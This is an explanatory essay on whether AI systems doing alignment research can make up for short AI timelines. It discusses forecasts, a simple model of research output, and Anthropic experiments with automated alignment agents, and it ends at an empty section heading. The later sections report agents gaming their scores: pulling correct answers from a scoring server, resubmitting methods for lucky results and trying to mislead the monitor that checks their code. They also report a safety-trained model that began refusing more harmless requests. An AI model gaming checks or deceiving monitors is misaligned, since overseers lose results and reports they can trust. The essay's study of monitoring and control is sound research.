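# Can automated alignment research make up for short AI timelines?

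## Short timelines and the plan to have AI do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever people use them for. The large AI companies do both, and much of the argument about catastrophic risk from AI depends on how far alignment research will have progressed by the time capabilities research produces dangerous systems.

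In this debate, a timeline is the time until AI is capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous if misaligned, and a short timeline is one of a few years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described a short timeline in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). In his scenario, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and the companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. These dates were his median estimate, and he thought progress could be faster.

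### Why less time usually means less preparation

Short timelines are usually considered bad news because they leave researchers less time to work. Suppose that aligning very capable AI takes a fixed number of researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the progress a competent human researcher makes in a year without AI help. If the job takes 3,000 researcher-years, 300 people can finish it in ten years. If dangerous AI arrives after three years, they will have done 900 researcher-years of work, and 70% of the job will remain. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real size of the job, but less time means less work gets done whatever the figures are. Hiring helps somewhat, but a field that needs experienced people can grow only so far in three years.

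Unfinished alignment research is only one of the risks of a short timeline. Misalignment leads to catastrophe only if developers fail to align a system, the safeguards around it (monitoring, containment, security against theft) also fail, and somebody puts the system to use before either problem is fixed. A short timeline makes all three more likely, because there is less time to solve alignment and build safeguards, and because the companies are probably in a race that none of them wants to lose by waiting. Hobbhahn, planning for a timeline of two to three years, assumed no major breakthrough in the methods for understanding and supervising AI, no major legislation or treaty, and a company that would accept a delay of three months at most.

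Because the three failures share a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. But the 50% could instead be an average over two equally likely cases: a short timeline in which each failure has an 80% chance, and a long one in which each has a 20% chance. The chance of all three is then 26%, almost all of it from the short timeline. Halving the chance of failing at alignment in the short case, from 80% to 40%, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the total to about 13%. The numbers are again only for illustration, but they show why it matters so much whether a short timeline really does imply poor preparation.

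### The proposal to automate the work

Short timelines may not mean little preparation, because the AI that shortens them could also do alignment research. In Hobbhahn's scenario, progress is fast because AI takes over AI research. If an AI can replace a top capabilities researcher, it can perhaps replace a top alignment researcher too, and a few calendar years might then contain many decades of alignment research. We can call this weakening of the link between short timelines and little preparation "decoupling". Hobbhahn's default plan relies on it. Under that plan, the first company to have such a system would use it largely for safety work, compressing 100 years of human safety research into less than one.

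Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that the field should aim for a "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. For alignment, this meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike thought that humans might be unable to find a complete solution unaided, but might be able to reach this smaller goal. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet or have to be fully aligned. He thought that a shortage of people was holding the field back, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress.

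Leike's case relied on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. If so, people could pick the best of a hundred or a million AI-generated proposals without being able to write any of them. He conceded a large drawback, which is that a system built to do alignment research might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the hours in experimental alignment research go to the same activities as other machine learning research, so a system that is good at one is probably close to being good at the other. He answered that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway.

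A year later the proposal became a company programme. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. The plan, as the introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) put it for podcast listeners, had two stages: build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The first stage had three parts:

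- a training method that works on tasks humans find hard to judge, partly by having AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight)
- automated searches for bad behaviour in the resulting model, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings
- a test of the whole procedure, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune (2024) reported that the company never delivered the computing power it had promised. These events are some evidence about how such a plan fares inside a company with products to ship, but not much about whether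 AI can do alignment research, because the team broke up before any model was good enough to try.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case most fully in a series of essays in 2025. One of them, *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do better research. In the safety loop, people use capable AI that they can access safely to get better at handling more capable AI, which gives them safe access to the next system, and so on. The aim is to keep the most capable systems within the range that people can handle safely. The safety loop can do this by widening that range fast enough, or by helping to restrain the capability loop, for instance if AI improves risk assessment or the monitoring technology that would make a slowdown enforceable.

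In Carlsmith's bad case, only the capability loop gets going, so AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on slow, scarce human labor. Automation then makes a short timeline worse than the usual inference suggests, because progress is fastest just before the danger point. The argument for automating alignment research is therefore partly defensive. Once the capability loop is running, human researchers alone will probably not have enough time unless alignment turns out to require little work or somebody slows capabilities research down.

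Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can contribute a great deal to safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He is not confident that it exists. AI might gain both abilities at once, or gain the second within weeks of the first, or developers might have the right systems and fail to get useful work out of them. He does expect that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, someone will probably have a capable enough AI researcher before humans lose control, though they may not have it for long enough.

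In the next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defines Leike's term "alignment MVP" as AI that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could work out everything themselves, or they could build an alignment MVP and work out the rest with its help.

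1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do an alignment researcher's work and much else besides.
2. So if humans can manage the first route, they can manage the second.
3. The reverse does not hold. Humans might be unable to align a superintelligence directly and still be able to build a trustworthy expert-level researcher that gets them the rest of the way.
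4. Even if both routes are open, the second is probably faster and cheaper, because the MVP looks much easier to build and the remaining work then goes at machine speed.

The first three steps are hard to fault, but they only compare the difficulty of two projects and leave open whether either is feasible in the time available. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Carlsmith grants is open to dispute. That step depends on whether a system much easier to align than a superintelligence can do expert-level research. He also compares alignment with capabilities research. People expect humans to automate capabilities research and let the automated researchers continue, rather than build superintelligence themselves, and he sees no reason to picture alignment differently.

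Humans could use an alignment MVP without handing everything over. They could keep checking its work and step in only when they saw a problem, so their speed need not limit the research. Carlsmith lists three things that still have to go right. People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad, including research that no experiment can test. The AI must not be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), or people must get good work out of it even if it is. And companies must give the work enough time, computing power and staff. He thinks any of these could plausibly fail, and he still wants developers to hold capabilities back where they can.

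Some people reject the plan because they think AI labour will be some mixture of useless and unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. By Carlsmith's account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the problem, go further and think that ordinary human researchers aren't up to it either. They think the world would need a long pause, and researchers with enhanced abilities, before it could safely use advanced AI for alignment research at all. If they are right, automated research can't make up for a short timeline, which is then as bad as it looks or worse. Carlsmith replies mostly by appealing to the burden of proof. He argues that a long global pause is hard to get, and that it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. That is a good reason to try the plan,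 but it gives a company no grounds for counting on success.

### Where the laboratories stand at the end of 2026

AI systems can now do part of a researcher's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met its goal of building such a system by its own metrics. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every day of human work. This ratio measures effort and may be a poor guide to results. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

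Anthropic reports similar gains in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the second figure overstates the true gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thought somewhat high. The models are weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked its best model to suggest the next step at moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and a second model judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the figure was about 20%. None of these figures separates alignment research from capabilities research.

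Both companies intend to use the automation for alignment. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 to work on alignment as well as deep learning. One reason the company thinks it needs the help, according to *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, is that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's trained behaviour carries over to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. Anthropic's reasoning is closer to Carlsmith's. It argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research needs to keep pace. The company has already had a weaker Claude model try to correct a stronger one. Once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, Anthropic might want it to align its own successors directly.

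Neither company now proposes to rely on automated alignment research alone. Pachocki wants to combine it with slowing down, and believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he asks for legal speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people. He also announces that Anthropic will delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In Carlsmith's terms, both companies hope to run the safety loop while slowing the capability loop. OpenAI acknowledges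 that the safety loop may not work: "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

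## Measuring preparation by research done instead of years passed

Automated alignment research can make up for a short timeline only if enough of it gets done before AI becomes dangerous. A simple model shows what that amount depends on. Both the model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A simple model

Suppose that R alignment researchers work for T years before AI can help them much. AI then begins to speed up both alignment and capabilities research. At that point AI is not yet catastrophically dangerous, and people working without AI help would need another K years of capabilities research to make it so. If AI makes capabilities research c times faster, this automated phase lasts K/c calendar years. If AI also makes alignment research a times faster, the R researchers do R·a researcher-years of work in each of those years. The total amount of alignment research, W, is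 then

**W = R·T + R·K·(a/c)**

The first term is the work done before automation, and the second is the work done during the automated phase. The timeline is T + K/c years.

Suppose there are 200 researchers, two years before automation, and K = 5. If AI speeds up both fields tenfold, the automated phase lasts six months. The researchers do 400 researcher-years of work before it and the equivalent of 1,000 during it, so W is 1,400. Without AI help, the same capability progress would have taken five years, and 200 people would also have done 1,000 researcher-years of work. Speeding up both fields equally therefore cuts the timeline from seven years to two and a half without reducing the total amount of alignment research.

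Unequal speed-ups change the total a lot. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research only three times faster, W falls to 700. If alignment research instead becomes ten times faster and capabilities research three times faster, the automated phase lasts 20 months and W is about 3,730. The amount of alignment research done in this phase depends only on the ratio a/c, so if AI sped up both fields a hundredfold, the phase would last 18 days and W would still be 1,400.

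The years before automation still count, however. If automation starts after ten years instead of two, and the speed-ups are equal, W is 3,000, which is 1,600 more than on the short timeline. The difference is the work 200 people do in eight years, and it stays the same as long as both timelines have the same ratio of a to c. For the short timeline to reach 3,000, a would have to be 2.6 times c.

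Decoupling is therefore a matter of degree. If AI does not help alignment research (a = 1), W is R times the timeline, and calendar time is a perfect measure of preparation. With a = 1 and c = 10, starting automation after two years gives 500 researcher-years and starting it after ten gives 2,100, so the short timeline allows 24% as much research as the long one. This share rises to 47% when a = c, and to 70% when a = 10 and c = 3. Full decoupling would be 100%, which the share approaches as a/c grows but never reaches.

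The reason a timeline is short also matters. A large c does not reduce W if a is equally large. Each year taken off T reduces W by 200 researcher-years. A small K means AI becomes dangerous soon after it becomes useful, which is Carlsmith's worry about the "sweet spot". With K = 1, T = 2 and equal speed-ups, W is only 600 researcher-years.

### Estimates of K and c

Forecasters have estimated K and c. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to improve AI without AI help and with a fixed stock of hardware. They estimated about 4 years to get from an AI that outdoes the best human coders to one that outdoes the best AI researchers, another 19 years to get to a vastly better AI researcher, and another 95 to get to superintelligence. They also estimated that AI help would make progress 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder, 25 times as fast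 with the superhuman researcher, and 250 times as fast with the vastly better one. On their central estimates, all 118 years of work would take roughly one calendar year.

If alignment research sped up just as much, 200 researchers would do 23,600 researcher-years of work in that year, and it would hardly matter whether they had worked for two years or ten beforehand. If the alignment speed-up stayed at 5, they would do about 1,000 researcher-years. If AI is already dangerous when it outdoes the best AI researchers, K is 4 instead of 118. The 200 researchers would then do only 800 researcher-years, even with equal speed-ups.

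These estimates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the step to superintelligence ran from 2.4 to one million years of human work, and they later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, partly because it projects less help from AI before that point. That delay would give 200 people time for another 600 to 1,000 researcher-years of work before automation.

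Because the speed-ups change so much along the way, we have to apply the formula separately to each stretch of capability progress, using the ratio a/c for that stretch. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, 95 of the 118 years of progress come in the last stretch, so most of W depends on whether alignment research can keep up with capability progress then.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that automated alignment research won't make up for short timelines, at least if companies or countries race. Faster development leaves less time at each level of capability, so less safety progress is expected before AI reaches the next level. This is correct unless a rises along with c.

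In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which capabilities research speeds up but safety research does not. The main figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows down. Capabilities research becomes 28 times faster over this period, partly because computing power grows, but each month of safety research continues to remove 8.3% of the danger still ahead. AI covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three quarters of the total danger. Three months of safety research at the usual rate would remove less than a quarter of that danger.

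Slowing capabilities research also improves the ratio. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tracks capability by accumulated research instead of months, much as K does. In that paper's scenario, halving the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research slows that research to 71% of the pace it would otherwise have. Growth in the total stock of computing power makes up for part of the cut, so the 18 months become about 22, which gives safety researchers 23% more time. In the invented example with equal tenfold speed-ups, an automated phase 23% longer would raise W from 1,400 to about 1,600. The drawback in Gan's model is that people spend longer using systems that are already somewhat dangerous.

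### When more capable AI needs more alignment research

The discussion so far has treated alignment as a fixed amount of work, but more capable systems may need more. In his 2024 post *safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks how much investment in safety it takes to avert the risk at each level of a dangerous technology's capability. Some problems have a solution that, once found, takes little effort to apply, such as using fire-resistant materials in buildings, so the required investment stops growing. Other problems are more like computer security, where each advance in the technology opens new lines of attack and the requirement keeps climbing. Many are a mixture, with one large problem to solve and a smaller amount of ongoing work. If we measure investment in both safety and capability in researcher-months, the ratio between them is the "safety tax".

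If alignment has a lasting solution, a long automated phase is helpful, because further capability progress creates no new work once researchers find the solution. If alignment is more like computer security, capability progress during the automated phase keeps adding to the research required. Suppose that the requirement starts at zero when automation begins and grows by 300 researcher-years with every year's worth of unassisted capability progress. If automation speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, 200 alignment researchers supply only 200 researcher-years for each year's worth of progress. The other 100 have to come from work done before automation. Two years of earlier work (400 researcher-years) can cover the shortfall for four years' worth of progress, so it runs out before K reaches 5. Ten years of earlier work would cover 20 years' worth. If alignment research speeds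 up threefold and capabilities research tenfold, the two years of earlier work run out in less than two years' worth of progress.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that for AI the requirement probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning smarter ones. Between these stages, AI could have automated one research field almost completely and another hardly at all. Cotton-Barratt expects less of this unevenness earlier, because automation then moves at human speed. He also expects less of it later, when AI can do every kind of research and the balance between fields depends on where people direct computing power.

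If this is right, a/c is hardest to predict when the requirement is highest. A good average a/c over the whole automated phase would help little if alignment research fell behind at that point. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will get the earlier start, partly because its results are easier to measure, though he points out safety research could pull ahead.

### What early human research is worth

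The basic formula adds exactly one researcher-year to W for each researcher-year of work done before automation. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel disputes this kind of accounting in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and AI does more of it than humans. People implicitly rely on this model when they say that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do it. Human research today is then a small part of the total. In the multiplicative model, humans supervise AI systems that work like graduate students, and progress depends on how well the humans direct and judge the output. What they learn now makes all later AI labour more productive, so it could be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

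Suppose the automated phase produces research in proportion to the research done before it. If 400 researcher-years of early work on a short timeline lead to 1,000 more in the automated phase, then 2,000 on a long timeline lead to 5,000 more. The totals are 1,400 and 7,000, so the short timeline allows only 20% as much research as the long one. That is slightly worse than the 24% we found when AI did not help alignment research at all, even though AI has nearly tripled the research done on the short timeline.

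Commenters on Gietelink Oldenziel's post questioned whether human understanding would remain the bottleneck. One expected that people would be held back for longer by being unable to deploy the more powerful AI safely. On that view, the best preparation is research on oversight, which would help with every alignment problem at once. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody has a scientific way to estimate the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, so people can't know whether better oversight has made a stronger model safe to use, and that finding out would itself take fundamental research.

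Another commenter suggested dividing early work by how it interacts with automation. In this view, people should now do the work that has to be finished before AI can safely help, the work that AI will do little to speed up (such as very conceptual questions), and the work that could turn a problem AI cannot help with into one that it can. This seems more useful than choosing one model for the whole field, because a theory that lets AI systems work on a problem they otherwise couldn't is worth far more than an experiment that an AI could repeat in an afternoon.

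Long timelines also give the field time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. If the number of alignment researchers starts at 200 and grows by 20% a year until automation, there are 288 after two years and about 1,240 after ten. With equal speed-ups and no further hiring, W is about 1,900 on the short timeline and 11,400 on the long one, which widens the gap to a factor of six. But this calculation assumes that AI multiplies the work of each human researcher. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, an organisation can take on as many AI workers as it can pay for, without the delays of recruiting people. If those workers need little supervision, the number of human researchers when automation begins matters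 much less.

Early research could also lose its value as AI changes. Gan examines this in the 18-month scenario by moving a year of extra safety research, with capabilities research on hold, to different dates. If safety research stays equally productive and none of its results go out of date, starting immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. If instead half of the early knowledge is lost along the way, waiting two months is negligibly better. A long wait helps only if both happen. The best starting date is then about nine months in, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, but starting immediately still gets most of the benefit by lowering it to 30%.

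### The chance of failure on short and long timelines

When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, it is reasonable to guess that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Doubling the research therefore does not necessarily halve the risk. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a formula for this chance. If the problem takes between x and y units of work, the chance of having solved it after z units is log(z/x)/log(y/x).

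Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the same idea to AI. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare the total resources safety work would receive if human-level AI came within 20 years with the total if it came in 20 to 70 years. The median of five estimates was that the total would be ten times as large in the later case. His model did not include AI doing the research.

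The table adds the assumption that solving alignment takes between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. It uses the basic model again, with 200 researchers and K = 5. Automation begins after two years in the short case and after ten in the long case.

| Speed-ups | W, short | W, long | Chance of failure, short | Chance of failure, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 10 | 500 | 2,100 | 77% | 56% |
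| a = 3, c = 10 | 700 | 2,300 | 72% | 55% |
| a = 10, c = 10 | 1,400 | 3,000 | 62% | 51% |
| a = 10, c = 3 | 3,730 | 5,330 | 48% | 42% |

When AI does not help alignment research, the short timeline is 21 percentage points more likely to end in failure than the longer one. Equal speed-ups cut the difference to 11 points. In the multiplicative case above, with 1,400 and 7,000 researcher-years, the difference rises again to 23 points. If human and AI research add up instead, decoupling also changes the value of extra research now. On the short timeline, another 100 researcher-years before automation reduce the chance of failure by 2.6 points when a = 1, but by only 1 point when a = c = 10.

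Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that people who have become more worried because AI might speed up capabilities research, but have not yet considered that it might also speed up alignment research, should take the second possibility as good news. He did not know the net effect on the risk for someone who already considers both. In the model, it depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. With no AI help in either field and T = 2, the timeline is seven years and the chance of failure is 62%. A tenfold speed-up of capabilities research raises that chance to 77%. Adding a tenfold speed-up of alignment research brings it back to 62%, but adding a threefold one only lowers it to 72%. Whether the alignment speed-up can keep pace is an empirical question, and both speed-ups may be limited by steps that must be done in order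 and that extra labour cannot shorten.

Real short and long timelines probably differ in more than T. Forethought expects the automated phase to be slower if it starts later, because whatever makes AI hard to improve would both delay automation and slow the progress that follows. Suppose a is 10 in both cases, but c is 20 on the short timeline and 5 on the long one. W is then 900 on the short timeline and 4,000 on the long one, and the chances of failure are 68% and 47%. The difference is again 21 percentage points, the same as if AI had done nothing for alignment research. Forethought also argues that short timelines could be safer than they look, because they make it more likely that superintelligence will come from today's methods. These methods start by training models on human writing, which gives the models a good understanding of human values, so alignment might take less work. Forethought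 still thinks the risk of AI taking over is probably lower on longer timelines.

A catastrophe also requires failed safeguards and a decision to use the system anyway. If each of these has the probability assumed earlier (80% on a short timeline, 20% on a long one), equal speed-ups reduce the chance of catastrophe on the short timeline from 49% to 40%, compared with about 2% on the long timeline. AI could help build safeguards too, but legislation and agreements between companies would still take calendar time.

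## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

The calculations above used invented values for a, the speed-up of alignment research, and nobody has measured that speed-up for the whole field. The most direct evidence comes from two Anthropic experiments in 2026 with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret results with little human direction. In both, the agents had a score to improve, which made their work easier to automate than most alignment research.

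### A weak model supervising a strong one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. The result can range from the strong model doing no better than the weak one to it doing as well as if all the labels had been correct. The best result is possible when the strong model already has most of the ability and the labels only have to bring it out.

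Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of agents. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

**PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)**

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.75. In the experiment, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

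Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, and they shared findings and code. They could not see the correct answers but could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After 800 agent-hours, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

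The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates how much better the agents were. If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they chose methods by their results on the same test that produced the final score.

The methods' results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on checking computer code. The latter was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

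Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, corrects the labels using the strong model's own opinions, and retrains the model on the result. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's opinions about the production data were too weak to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that they asked for those opinions in too simple a way, and they tried only one method, so the trial is weak evidence about whether such methods can work at that scale.

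The agents made much more progress when they started in different directions. The researchers suggested a vague starting point to each, such as looking at the model's internal workings or reweighting training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and finished with a little under three times the human score. More detailed guidance hurt performance in trial runs, where agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could test an idea in a small experiment and drop it if it failed.

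The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Some found patterns in the data that let them ignore the weak teacher, and some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but people had to look for them.

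### Ten measurable alignment failures

The second experiment covered more problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can measure. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), obeying harmful requests that come in a disguise, and power seeking. For each failure, the authors picked a small open model that showed it clearly, and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure away. Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each of the five then repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours:

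1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. Methods could not use benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the result went up on a shared leaderboard.

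Methods were scored on the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, even though its ordinary average is 53%.

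Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. In further runs, teams of 12 agents, given a week per model, reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

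These methods generalised better than those in the first experiment, probably because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on just one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is reading), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Long searches also had limits, as the winning method on deception did no better in the Petri audit than one from the middle of the leaderboard.

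Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by roughly 10 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check for damage to the models' general abilities because its tests were too small to distinguish such drops from noise. The evidence better supports the paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

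#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

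For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six people closed 20% on average. But it puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

The rules also favoured the agents. The humans wrote down a method and never saw its results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of that advantage is luck, since the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and also passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea that did both. Chen and colleagues take this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct contest. The clearest difference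 is cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, and a researcher costs $150.

Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Thirty runs that started from a human proposal got similar results to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents still converged on a few approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. Convergence did little harm here, unlike in the weak-to-strong experiment, perhaps because the literature already contained good methods for these failures.

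#### How often the agents cheated

A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to resemble a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none is among the methods the paper reports.

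The true rate may be higher, because monitors miss some cases. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well AI models find reward hacking in 169 long records of agents doing research. Half of the records contained at most one offending command, typically among hundreds of legitimate ones. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. This task was harder than the one in Chen and colleagues' study, because the monitor had to identify the exact commands, and the researchers had planted most of the hacks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but that would not help against a scheming model.

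#### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

In the part of the same study closest to a company's real work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and it tried more than 50 datasets in 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through the full training, closes 72%.

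This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, but the two scores are not quite comparable. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score, while Anthropic's own training has to address far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

A small experiment outside Anthropic had similarly mixed results. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol had twelve hours to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its safety training removed. Another AI model graded every answer three times. On questions the agent had not used while improving the model, the number of gradings that found harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for the official Gemma release. But on harmless requests, the number of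 gradings that found a refusal rose from 0 to 25 out of 348, which exceeded the experiment's limit of a five-percentage-point increase. The agent had stayed within that limit on the questions it could practise on.

### Speed-ups in everyday research

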